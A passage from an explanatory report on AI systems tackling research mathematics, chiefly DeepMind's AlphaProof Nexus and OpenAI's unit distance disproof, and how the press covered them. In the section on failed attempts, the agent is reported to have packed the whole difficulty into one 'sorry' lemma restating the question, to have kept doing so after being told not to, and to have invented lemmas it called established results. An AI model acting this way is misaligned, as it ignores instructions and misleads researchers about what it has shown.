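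5. The team wrote a new Lean statement, saying that this example disproves Green's conjecture.
6. The agent proved the statement.

The counterexample came with a "separating functional", a rule that assigns a number to every function. The rule gives some function in one collection a number beyond any it can give to functions in the other, so the two collections cannot be the same. The experiments used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so a small difference found that way could have been a rounding error, a possibility the agent's proof ruled out.

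However, the agent received the example, a group and a functional, and had to confirm that it worked, whereas in Erdős problems 12 and 846 it had invented the sets itself. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not make clear who or what directed the numerical experiments. Whoever or whatever did deserves much of the credit, because each function on a group of three elements is only a list of three complex numbers, and the difficulty was mostly in knowing where to look.

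In the first stage, as in the density cases, the agent correctly answered a question nobody had meant to ask. Here the person who posed the problem could correct the mistake, but Erdős died in 1996, so for his problems the team had to rely on Bloom's knowledge of his work.

Green contributed only that clarification to the paper. In May, Firsching and Bogdan Georgiev were preparing a separate paper on the result.

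### Explaining the finished proofs

A correct Lean proof can still be very hard to read. Six authors, including Bérczi, Wagner and Firsching, wrote versions in ordinary language, with help from drafts the agent generated. They also had to choose what to present. For example, the agent had found several proofs of problem 12(ii), and they wrote up the first.

These versions follow the agent closely. The one for problem 12 keeps the unnecessary condition about evenly spaced numbers, which a mathematician reworking the argument would probably have dropped. No compiler checked the prose, and the first version of the paper contains slips. The summary of problem 741(ii) is missing a "cannot", so it describes the opposite of what the agent proved, and the link for that proof leads to the file for problem 12.

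Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen and his co-authors did much more with a result in quantum optics. The question was whether standard laboratory equipment can produce certain GHZ states of light. In these states, each of N photons has D possible modes, and measurements always find all the photons in the same mode. The equipment consists of sources that emit photons in pairs, plus components such as mirrors and beam splitters.

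*A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026) describes how this becomes a problem about networks. Each photon's path is a point, each possible pair of photons is a link, and colours on the links stand for the modes. Each link also has a complex number as its weight. To find an outcome's amplitude, which determines its probability, one multiplies the weights of the links in each way of pairing off all the points, then adds the products. For a GHZ state, the total must be 1 when all the points have the same colour and 0 otherwise. Contributors to Formal Conjectures had to build all of this in Lean, including a procedure that runs through the possible pairings, before the agent could start.

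The agent proved that no choice of weights works when D = N, for any even N from 4 upwards. It considered one photon, which must have been created with one of N − 1 possible partners. Each possible partner can rule out at most one of the N colours for the proof, so at least one colour remains. For any proposed set of weights, the agent used such a colour to construct a weighted sum of the amplitudes that is zero for the state those weights produce but not for the GHZ state, so the two states cannot be the same.

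Krenn and his co-authors then extended the theorem to all D greater than N with a short argument. Removing every link that has a surplus colour leaves the other amplitudes unchanged, so a solution with more than N colours would yield one with exactly N. They also worked through the four-photon case by hand and explained the proof in physical terms. The weighted sum corresponds to measurements on the photons, chosen to suit the proposed arrangement of equipment. In these measurements, the GHZ state sometimes gives an outcome that the proposed arrangement can never give, because every way of pairing the photons contributes zero amplitude to that outcome.

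In a table of results on the problem, Krenn and colleagues call their proof "human-digested" and mark three later ones as "Not human-digested". One of these is a computer-checked proof from September 2026 that Rishi Rajasekaran obtained with the AI tools Codex and Claude. It shows that D can be at most 2 whenever N is 6 or more. The four-photon case was settled in 2023, so the agent's theorem is now a special case of known results. Rajasekaran's proof has not replaced the explanation of why such states are impossible, which is mostly the work of people.

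### What failed attempts were worth

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the mathematicians they worked with found the agent's attempts improved their understanding of a problem even when it could not solve it. A failed attempt leaves a sketch, a Lean file that compiles but has `sorry` in place of some steps. The mathematicians could go straight to those gaps without checking the rest.

The Decoder repeated this testimony, but it comes from the system's developers, who do not name the mathematicians or say how many there were. Some of these mathematicians may have co-written the paper, as Bérczi did. People who chose to work closely with a new system are also more likely than others to have found it useful.

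The paper's work on the graph reconstruction conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in combinatorics, gives the claim some support. Suppose someone takes a network with at least three points, makes one copy for each point, and deletes a different point from each copy. The conjecture is that the resulting copies determine the original network.

DeepMind's researchers used AlphaEvolve, their earlier system that searches for programs, to help formulate two related conjectures and a proposed method of reconstruction. These concern bipartite networks, whose points fall into two groups with links only between the groups. The agent proved one of the conjectures under strong conditions. The network must stay connected when any one point is removed, and no two points may have both the same number of neighbours and neighbours with the same numbers of neighbours. The agent could not prove that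 the full method works, but its sketches clarified the structure of the problem and led to simpler versions of the conjectures.

The researchers examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of problems that the agent had failed to solve. It had often put the whole difficulty into a single `sorry`, attached to a lemma that repeated the original question in slightly different words, and it kept doing this after they instructed it not to. In other sketches, it relied on lemmas that it described as established results in the literature, but the researchers found that it had made them up.

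A mathematician who receives such a sketch can see exactly where the gap is, whereas an error in an informal proof can go unnoticed. But someone still has to judge whether the missing step is any easier than the original problem and whether a cited theorem exists. Failed attempts are therefore likely to help specialists most, and the people who gave testimony knew their problems well.

### How far "autonomously" applies

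The record supports calling one part of the work autonomous, the search that starts from a fixed Lean file and ends with a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues use the word this narrowly when they write about Green's problem. They say the agent "autonomously" solved the real-valued version and "autonomously" proved that the counterexample works, but only "helped resolve" the problem as a whole. They are less careful about the Erdős problems, writing that the agent autonomously resolved all nine, including the two whose statements people had to correct along the way.

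Anyone can check the Lean proofs, but they don't show whether somebody intervened while the agent was working. DeepMind's statement on available materials lists proofs but no records of the runs. The best evidence that nobody intervened comes from the later comparison of four agent designs. For each of the nine problems, the researchers made 100 attempts with the basic agent, 100 with a version that could also call AlphaProof, and ten with each of the two designs that used evolutionary search. It is hard to believe that anyone guided the agents through 220 attempts per problem. The basic agent also solved all nine problems with a prompt that contains no hints, so it did not need a mathematician's help during the search.

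Those runs began with problems that people had already selected and stated, and that the researchers knew the system could solve. The runs are good evidence about the search but not about the work that came before it.

Other mathematicians use the word in much the same way. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their test as evaluating models "autonomously", although Bloom chose the 68 problems from the 652 that were open. Tao was more explicit in January. He described the AI's work on problem 728 as done "more or less autonomously", but added that the AI had received some feedback after an initial attempt and that the community on Bloom's site had reconstructed the spirit of the problem. Problem 741(i) needed the same kind of reconstruction, and without it the agent's answer would have been no.

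## How the press and AI commentators reported it

Most people who heard about AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026 did so through technology sites, news digests and YouTube channels. Four general web searches found no stories from May or June in a large international newspaper or science magazine, but they may have missed a short item because they didn't check each outlet's archive. OpenAI's unit distance result got much wider attention, including stories in Nature, Scientific American, the Guardian, Smithsonian and Live Science.

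### Who covered which result

The earliest dated story on DeepMind's system, Miller's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026), appeared on an investment site on 23 May, two days after the paper. Miller said the system would affect cryptography as well as mathematical research, though Tsoukalas and colleagues reported no results in cryptography.

Several more stories came out on 25 and 26 May, while DeepMind's researchers were describing the work on X. The fullest was published on 25 May by The Decoder, a technology news site. *Google's AI solves math problems humans could not crack for 56 years* (Mudgal, 2026) appeared the same day on the Indian news app Inshorts, which gave a three-sentence version and credited Times Now. *谷歌 AI 框架 AlphaProof Nexus 攻克 2 道悬置 56 年数学难题* (Gu Yuan 故渊, 2026) reported the result on the Chinese technology site IT Home on 26 May. An AI news aggregator ran an undated post under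 the headline *Google Tops OpenAI*.

Fewer journalists had studied the paper than one would guess from the number of headlines. Two long English chart descriptions in Gu's story match The Decoder's word for word, and the story gives the findings in nearly the same order.

In its AI newsletter of 26 May, Axios (2026) covered computer-checked proofs in Lean without mentioning AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind researchers had been promoting the day before. The item, headed "AI's math moment", was about proofs from a startup called Axiom Math, which had told Axios that five journals had accepted them. It also mentioned OpenAI's unit distance result. The item ran second, after an interview with Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

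Three days later, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) listed two significant solutions by language models from the previous month. One was the solution to problem 1196 that Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.4 Pro, and the other was OpenAI's. The article does not mention AlphaProof Nexus, although much of it is about Lean and the magazine interviewed Bloom, whose reading of "density" had changed the answer to one of DeepMind's nine problems.

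On 1 June, Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported the unit distance result and quoted the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Daniel Litt.

DeepMind's paper got some further coverage when it appeared in *Science* in October. In *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang (2026) reported the view in the journal's accompanying commentary that the era of AI in research mathematics had arrived. Zhang also reported that some mathematicians fear heavy use of AI will weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs, but named none of them.

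| Story | Date in 2026 | Headline | Outside mathematician quoted | Gave the 353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 25 May | "Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems for a few hundred dollars" | Only on other results | Yes |
| Mudgal, Inshorts | 25 May | "Google's AI solves math problems humans could not crack for 56 years" | No | No |
| Gu, IT Home | 26 May | Google's AI framework AlphaProof Nexus cracks two maths problems left open for 56 years (translated) | No | Yes |
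| *Google Tops OpenAI* | Undated | "Google Tops OpenAI: AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Unsolved Erdős Math Problems" | No | No |
| Zhang, *Science and Technology Daily* | 12 October (repost) | "DeepMind" AI system explores research-level maths problems (translated) | No | Yes |
| Axios | 26 May | "AI's math moment" | Only on OpenAI's result | Story about other results |
| Physics World | 29 May | "AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics" | Yes | Story about other results |
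| Ars Technica | 1 June | "An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans for 80 years" | Yes | Story about other results |

The five stories about AlphaProof Nexus give the views of DeepMind's researchers on their own results but little outside opinion, and none quotes an outside mathematician on the system. The Decoder quoted Gowers and Tao, but only about proofs from OpenAI's models.

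Three of the five gave the number of statements attempted. The Decoder compared the nine successes out of 353 with Tao's earlier estimate that AI succeeds on one or two per cent of Erdős problems, mostly easier ones. The figures are close, but Tao was talking about Erdős problems in general, while DeepMind's agent worked only on statements that someone had already managed to write in Lean.

### Fifty-six years

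Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that two of the questions had been open for 56 years. The Decoder and Gu also said two, but other accounts said "some". Mudgal reported nine solved problems, "including some unsolved for 56 years". Karanjkar (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Nexus*, a post on a blogging site for programmers, slightly overstated the time as "over 56 years".

The two questions, both parts of problem 12, were indeed 56 years old. "Humans could not crack", in Mudgal's headline, suggests that people had kept trying all that time and failed. Some did try, but a small change to Erdős and Sárközy's 1970 construction would have been enough to settle the questions.

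The Decoder's headline called the problems "decades-old", which is less exciting but more accurate. The latest date that DeepMind's researchers give for any of the nine is 1996, so all were about 30 years old or more. Mudgal also attributed all nine to Erdős, who never posed the variant of problem 26.

### A few hundred dollars

Reports often mentioned the price, and The Decoder put it in its headline. The figure in the paper is an inference cost, the cost of running the models. It excludes the years of work by volunteers and researchers on Lean, its library and the formal statements, and the salaries of the people who checked the results.

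*DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026), a blog post of 25 May, put the cost at "just a few hundred dollars per solution". That figure leaves out the failed attempts and makes it sound as if a few hundred dollars would buy a solution. If, for illustration, each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the full run would have cost $105,900, or almost $11,800 for each of the nine problems solved.

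Assuming that every attempt cost the same is probably too generous, since a typical failure likely cost more than a typical success. The agent could stop as soon as it had a proof, but it gave up on a statement only after 3,000 episodes, each a working session in which the model revises a draft. The result might still be cheap compared with employing a mathematician for a year, but the published price is not enough to work that out.

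The Decoder and Gu made a smaller slip in reporting the price. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave it only for the Erdős problems, but both stories put it after a list that included the OEIS conjectures, the question about Hilbert functions and the improved bound in optimization, so a reader would naturally assume it applied to everything on the list.

### Nine to one

The aggregator's post described DeepMind as "outperforming OpenAI's breakthrough nine to one". It also mentioned that OpenAI had once withdrawn a claim to have solved ten problems, which further framed the story as a contest between the two companies.

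The nine are Lean statements from seven entries in Bloom's catalogue, so counting entries would make the score seven to one. The agent answered the main question or questions in only four of those entries (125, 152, 741 and 846), and 125 counts only if "density" means lower density. Counting only these entries would make the score four to one, or three to one without 125. None of these scores reflects how hard the problems were.

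The comparison fails mainly because it ignores difficulty. Bloom's short list of exceptional problems solved by AI includes the unit distance conjecture but none of DeepMind's nine. A count that gives each of the nine the same weight as the unit distance conjecture reflects how finely Formal Conjectures divides its entries as much as any difference between the two systems. The score also can't be converted into a success rate, because OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried. The post omitted the number DeepMind had tried, which the paper gives in the first sentence that mentions the results.

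The same post also described the nine problems as "considered some of the hardest unsolved questions in mathematics". That description is hard to reconcile with the two-paragraph proof for problem 138, or with problem 846, whose answer follows from a 2024 paper.

The post's explanation of the method was also wrong. According to the post, the agent works through a "reinforcement learning loop". Reinforcement learning trains a model by changing it in response to rewards. DeepMind did use it to train AlphaProof, which the full-featured agent can call for help, but the loop between Gemini and the compiler does not change Gemini.

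### Whether Lean makes review unnecessary

The blog post of 25 May said that incorrect proofs fail to compile, "eliminating the need for human peer review". Compilation does remove one part of a referee's job, checking for gaps in the logic, which saves a great deal of work on long arguments by language models.

But referees also ask whether a theorem is the intended one and whether it is new. Lean accepted the first answer to problem 741(i), but correcting the problem's statement later reversed that answer. Its check also did not reveal that Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant had already published a paper on problem 846.

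The Decoder quoted a more modest claim from Tsoukalas and colleagues, that verification can be "a filter for determining which proofs merit human review". Such a filter is useful because people will read the proofs that pass it. *Science* published the paper after peer review.

David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about mathematics, raised a different objection. Bessis accepts that Lean can verify that a proof is correct. But according to Physics World, he worries that a person may be unable to follow a proof in Lean, and mathematicians often value a proof for what it teaches them. If such proofs become the norm, mathematicians could lose insight even as more theorems are proved.

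François Charton, an AI engineer at Axiom Math, replied in the same article that translation can work in both directions. A program could turn a Lean proof back into a sketch, a series of lemmas or ordinary prose that a mathematician can use. Charton has an interest in the answer because his employer makes a system that writes Lean proofs. DeepMind's project had already provided a small test of his claim. Its ordinary-language proofs are readable, which supports him, but the one for problem 12 still has its unnecessary condition, so readability alone did not lead anyone to improve that proof.

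### What Hassabis said, and when

On 25 May, the day DeepMind's researchers were posting about their results, a remark by their chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about artificial general intelligence (AGI) began to circulate on X. AGI usually means AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks. Valerio Capraro, a behavioural scientist, wrote that a major figure had finally had the courage to admit how far away AGI is. He quoted Hassabis as saying that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve".

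Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, shared the post a few hours later. In *This creates problems for the @Kevinroose narrative that AGI is near*, Marcus (2026) used it to challenge the technology journalist Kevin Roose. *Google’s AGI Bombshell Explained*, an article on Stork.AI, said that Hassabis had "just declared" that we are nowhere near AGI.

Hassabis made the remark in January, four months before the paper, while speaking to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in front of an audience at Davos. Kantrowitz (2026) released the recording as a podcast, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, on 21 January and published the conversation in writing eight days later. Anyone who read the remark in May as a verdict on AlphaProof Nexus or on OpenAI's proof was mistaken.

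The full exchange is in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about OpenAI head Sam Altman's suggestion that the industry had already "whooshed by" AGI and should talk about superintelligence instead. Hassabis disagreed. He defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the highest forms of creativity, such as Einstein's general relativity and the art of Picasso and Mozart. He said that solving a conjecture in mathematics was not enough, and that "coming up with a breakthrough conjecture" was much harder.

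Hassabis then made the remark about Erdős problems. He added that "it's good that we're doing those things", but that they were far from true invention, or from what someone like Srinivasa Ramanujan could have done. (Ramanujan, who died in 1920, was a largely self-taught Indian mathematician who discovered thousands of striking formulas.) The quotation that spread in May left out the compliment and the mention of Ramanujan. It also replaced the word "that", which referred to original creation in science and art, with "[AGI]". The substitution is fair enough, because Hassabis had just included such creation in his definition of AGI.

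His distinction fits AlphaProof Nexus quite well. The agent invented sets of numbers and a step schedule, but people, or in some cases the program Graffiti, had already posed the questions it worked on. His argument about what solving Erdős problems demonstrates was as good in May as it had been in January.

The AGI forecast Hassabis gave Kantrowitz was out of date by May. He told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2031 and 2036, but when Axios spoke to him in May, his central estimate was 2030 and he thought 2029 possible. He had also just told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee. The posts of 25 May therefore presented Hassabis as a sceptic about AGI less than a week after he had publicly described how close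 it might be.

Karanjkar used the newer forecast to argue the reverse. He put "AGI 2029" beside the nine solved problems in the post's title and wrote that the paper and Hassabis's forecast "are connected". Hassabis gave Axios other reasons for the forecast. He talked about AI agents and growing confidence that the leading laboratories were on the right technical path, and his example of AI speeding up its own development was the help engineers get from coding agents. Axios reported nothing from the interview about Erdős or mathematical proof.

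### Posts, forums and videos

DeepMind's researchers were enthusiastic but more restrained. One co-author, Anja Surina, announced the work on X in a post beginning "AlphaProof Nexus advancing research math, solving 9 Erdős problems & more!" She hoped that formal proof search would become "a collaborator in math discovery" and deepen human understanding.

Someone submitted The Decoder's story to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. An archived copy of the page shows no comments and only the one point that every submission starts with, so nobody else had voted for it by then. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since other threads on Hacker News or Reddit may have drawn more attention.

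The YouTube channel Two Minute Papers, which explains recent research, covered the result in a video called "DeepMind's New AI Found A Strange New Way To Think". According to *DeepMind AlphaProof Nexus* (2026), a machine-written summary of the video, the presenter said the system had solved 9 of 353 problems, a "failure rate" of 97.5 per cent, but stressed that even a few solutions to such old problems are remarkable. The video's title is more sensational than this account. The strange way to think is presumably the exchange between Gemini and the compiler, which is much like what people who write proofs in Lean do every day.

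Another video, *Google Just SOLVED MATH?!*, opens with DeepMind's history, from AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, to AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. It then turns to Hassabis's hope for a new golden age of discovery. Viewers who see the nine proofs as the next step in that sequence will expect something on the scale of AlphaFold, and would be surprised to learn that the success rate was 2.5 per cent and that much of the catalogue is obscure.

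### Why the coverage differed

DeepMind's timing was poor. The paper went online a day after OpenAI's announcement, when reporters who cover AI and mathematics already had a story to write. Google's developer conference was the same week and gave journalists plenty of other Google news. The researchers described their results on X on 25 May, a public holiday in both the United States and Britain.

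Timing does not explain Physics World's article, however, because it came out eight days after the paper. The article was about Erdős problems in general and had room to discuss problem 1196 at length. That problem was attractive because of its proof. Earlier solutions by language models had used standard techniques, but this one was less than a page long and took a route that specialists had not considered. Jared Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

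The unit distance conjecture was also easier to write about. It has a name and an eighty-year history, and a reporter can explain it with a few dots on a sheet of paper. AlphaProof Nexus's nine results were on unrelated subjects. None of them was well known, and some need a page of explanation before a reader can tell what the agent proved. Judging by Bloom's list of exceptions, OpenAI's result on the conjecture was also the more important piece of mathematics.

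OpenAI had made the reporting easier too. It gave several mathematicians early access to the proof and published their reactions, as Ars Technica noted, and nine of them wrote the companion paper. A journalist could quote a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, without interviewing anyone. Physics World took a quotation from the number theorist Arul Shankar from OpenAI's announcement. To get a similar quotation about AlphaProof Nexus, a reporter would have had to find someone outside the project who had read the proofs and was willing to say whether they mattered.

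Axios's item on Axiom Math suggests how much this kind of preparation can help. Axiom's proofs were in Lean, like DeepMind's, and the startup had no result as famous as OpenAI's. But it had an exclusive to offer and a well-known mathematician, Ken Ono, on staff to explain the work.

Publication in *Science* later helped DeepMind in some of the same ways. The journal ran a commentary on the paper, and the Science Media Center Germany sent journalists assessments by three mathematicians. The nine proofs were news again, even though much stronger results had appeared by then. Zhang drew on the commentary and reported the figure of 353, but still did not quote any mathematician by name.

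## What mathematicians said about OpenAI's unit distance disproof

Most of the mathematicians whom journalists quoted on the unit distance result had written their opinions for OpenAI. Nine of them wrote the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), which gives a shortened proof followed by a signed comment from each author. None doubted that the disproof was correct, and most called it impressive. They disagreed about how hard it had been to find and how much people can learn from it about geometry.

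Erdős believed that no arrangement of n points could have many more unit distances than his rescaled grid, which has n^(1+c/log log n). Sawin (2026) notes in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that Erdős stated this in two ways. The stronger conjecture is that the maximum is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C, and the weaker is that it is at most n^(1+o(1)). The model's point sets have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, which refutes both conjectures.

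### From a square grid to a tower of number fields

In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has four others at distance 1 but sixteen at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns the √65 distances into unit distances.

The sixteen directions come from factoring 65 with complex numbers. If the point (a, b) stands for a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the grid points are the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes can be factored further in the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair always gives a number at distance √65 from zero, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and multiplying each by 1, −1, i or −i gives all sixteen directions.

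Including the prime 17 doubles the number of directions to 32, at distance √1105, but the grid then needs about 17 times as many points to fit the longer distance. The next suitable prime, 29, requires an even larger increase. Because each doubling multiplies the number of points by more than the last, the exponent in Erdős's bound falls back towards 1.

The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. Tao explains the gain with a rough count in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. Suppose the construction uses t primes, all of size about T, in a number system of degree D, where specifying a number takes D ordinary fractions. (The Gaussian system has degree 2.) Each prime can split into D factors, which form D/2 mirror-image pairs like 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from every pair gives 2^(Dt/2) directions,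 and fitting them in takes about n = T^(Dt/2) points. The number of directions is therefore about n^(log 2 / log T). In Erdős's grid, D stays at 2, so T has to grow with n and the exponent log 2 / log T shrinks to zero. The model's construction lets D grow while T stays fixed, so the exponent stays fixed too.

The proof turns this idea into points in the plane as follows:

1. Enlarge the Gaussian system by adding more roots. In an example from Alon and colleagues, adding √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33 gives a system of degree 64. Among the Gaussian integers, the prime 101 has a single pair of factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. In the larger system it has 32 pairs, so this one prime offers 2^32 choices, more than four billion.
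2. Divide each product of chosen factors by its mirror image, which gives a number of absolute value 1. Among the Gaussian integers, for instance, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, and 3² + 4² = 5².
3. Read each number in the system as a complex number in every possible way, since √5 can stand for 2.236… or −2.236…. Ignoring mirror images, this gives a list of 32 complex numbers, which is a point in 64-dimensional space. The system's whole numbers, divided by a fixed denominator, form a regular lattice there that contains the numbers from step 2. The proof uses systems, called CM fields, in which a number with absolute value 1 in one reading has absolute value 1 in all of them.
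4. Take all the lattice points in a large box. From any point that is not too near the sides, a step by one of the numbers from step 2 leads to another point in the box.
5. Keep only the first complex number in each list. No two lattice points land in the same place, and every step still has length 1, so the result is a set of points in the plane with many unit distances.
6. Repeat this with systems of higher and higher degree.

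Larger systems also bring losses, which Tao's rough count leaves out. Factorization into primes usually stops being unique, and some combinations of factors then correspond to no actual number. The proof sorts the combinations into classes and keeps the largest, in which any two combinations differ by a factor that is an actual number. The lattice also tends to become sparser as the degree rises. Both losses stay within a fixed factor per dimension if the systems belong to an infinite tower of the kind Golod and Shafarevich constructed in 1964. With enough primes, or high enough powers of one prime, the gain per dimension exceeds the loss.

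In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) compares the unit distance proof with a simpler trick. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 distinct sums of two elements but only 25 distinct differences. Lists of d numbers from this set have 26^d sums and 25^d differences, so the excess of one becomes very large as the dimension d grows. The proof also starts from a small advantage and multiplies it by raising the dimension, but it must then fit the construction back into the plane.

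OpenAI's proof gives no value for δ, but the version in the companion paper gives about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin reached 0.014 by using many small primes, including some that split only partly, and by taking powers of them. According to Tao, the record had risen to about 0.0358 by July. Sawin also showed that, unless someone improves its basic steps, the argument cannot give an exponent above 1.243, which is below the upper bound of 4/3.

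With Sawin's exponent, doubling the number of points adds only about 1 per cent to the number of unit distances per point. A rough calculation that ignores constants suggests that his sets overtake Erdős's grid only when the number of points has around 10^21 digits. In computer experiments, the grid would therefore have kept producing more unit distances.

### What the model produced and what people added

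According to Sawin, Lijie Chen of OpenAI obtained the proof from an internal model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it. A footnote in the companion paper says that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "One shot" describes the successful attempt, and OpenAI did not say how many other attempts it had made. OpenAI therefore published an edited version of the model's output, though Bloom wrote that the original proof was "completely valid".

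OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which contains the original proof, names only the company as author. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch discussed this in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) and suggested in the comments that perhaps Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should have been authors. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that it was inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel".

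Another commenter was certain that OpenAI had tuned its prompts over many attempts. A third pointed out that the paper includes the exact prompt, an AI-written instruction to prove or disprove the conjecture. The wording matters because telling the model to look for a counterexample would have given it a large hint.

OpenAI also released a document about the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. In it, the model tries several arrangements and finds them no better than the grid. One starts with a collection of unit vectors and takes every possible sum of them, which gives only about n log n unit distances. Others use roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on a circle, or powers of (3 + 4i)/5. The model also tries several ways to prove the conjecture and gets stuck on each. It then raises the possibility that the best arrangements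 have coordinates of enormous algebraic degree, which could be a source of counterexamples, and concludes that "number fields deserve a closer look."

Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, found the chain of thought "deeply interesting". He noted that most of it went into looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The model went through ideas quickly until it reached the one that worked, then pursued it methodically. Shankar concluded that AI models can have original ideas and carry them out, a stronger claim than most of his co-authors made. OpenAI describes the chain-of-thought document as a rewritten summary, so it is good evidence of the kinds of idea the model tried but weaker evidence of how the search went. Timothy Gowers raised a related doubt, that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step the model writes down.

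The mathematicians simplified the proof considerably. The model had used a carefully balanced number of primes, which Alon and colleagues call "unnecessarily subtle". After reading its proof, Sawin saw that one prime is enough if it appears to a high power. Victor Wang suggested building the tower from quadratic extensions instead of cubic ones, which the model had used for reasons that remain unclear. The companion paper's proof takes only a few pages, and Wang thought this had helped the checking go smoothly. He wrote that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been longer.

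The full result had not yet been checked by computer when the Lean project's site listed *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* as a problem to formalize. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes a checked proof of a weaker theorem, based on a one-page argument by Alpöge. That theorem refutes only the stronger of Erdős's two conjectures.

### October 2025 and the choice of checkers

OpenAI had good reason to want outsiders to check the proof. In October 2025, Bubeck and his colleague Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 open Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. Bloom and other experts pointed out that mathematicians had already solved the problems. Bubeck backed down and deleted his post. The numbers match those from Sawhney and Sellke's search for lost solutions,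 so Bubeck and Weil had probably described successful literature searches as new mathematics.

After that, few mathematicians would have trusted OpenAI's claim about an 80-year-old conjecture without independent checks. This time Sellke and Sawhney checked the proof before the announcement and then sent it to specialists. They asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto because he knew about Golod and Shafarevich's towers, and he was soon convinced. Bloom, who had helped correct the October claim, also joined the nine. Scientific American describes the companion paper as "solicited by OpenAI".

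| Author | Earlier contact with the problem | Main subject of the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Heard Erdős lecture on it several times; worked on a related problem | The importance of the result |
| Thomas Bloom | Lists it as problem 90 | Why people missed the construction |
| Timothy Gowers | Had thought about it a little | How to measure a proof's difficulty |
| Daniel Litt | Had seen it on Bloom's site | Attention and specialization |
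| Will Sawin | Not stated | Why the obvious generalization fails |
| Arul Shankar | None | The originality of the proof |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Had briefly tried to find a counterexample | The difficulty of carrying out the idea |
| Victor Wang | Had attended lectures on it | Checking, and AI's use of published work |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | None | Missing citations and false proofs |

The group was well qualified to check the proof's correctness, because several members work on the number theory it uses. Fewer could judge what the result means for discrete geometry, and Litt left that question to others. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI chose the commentators, which could have made the comments more favorable, but Wood criticized the paper's citations and warned against drawing conclusions from a single success.

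Alon, a leading combinatorialist at Princeton, believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and called the solution "an outstanding achievement". Bloom had chosen the problem for a list of "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April, about a month before the announcement. He wrote the list because AI's successes with easier problems had led some people to assume that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. He also recorded Erdős's prize for a proof or disproof, which was $300 in 1982 and had risen to $500 by 1995.

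### Gowers's relief

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, heard about the result from Bubeck on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view", because a proof would mean it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned from an email that it was a disproof, and felt "a big relief".

Gowers explained that proving the unit distance conjecture would have needed a major new idea. In 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved a related question of Erdős's about the smallest number of different distances among n points. Mathematicians went on to solve many other problems with the tools that Guth and Katz brought into combinatorial geometry, but the unit distance conjecture remained open. Gowers could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and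 getting lucky, though he did not say that this had happened. OpenAI's later tests make luck a poor explanation, since the model reached the disproof in up to 48 per cent of attempts when given more computing time, according to *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026), a blog summary.

Gowers proposed comparing the difficulty of proofs by the length of the sequence of hints an expert would need to reconstruct them. He called this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after a standard measure of the length of an object's shortest description. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible sequences. Gowers thought a surprising hint should count for more than its length.

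For the unit distance disproof, he suggested three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
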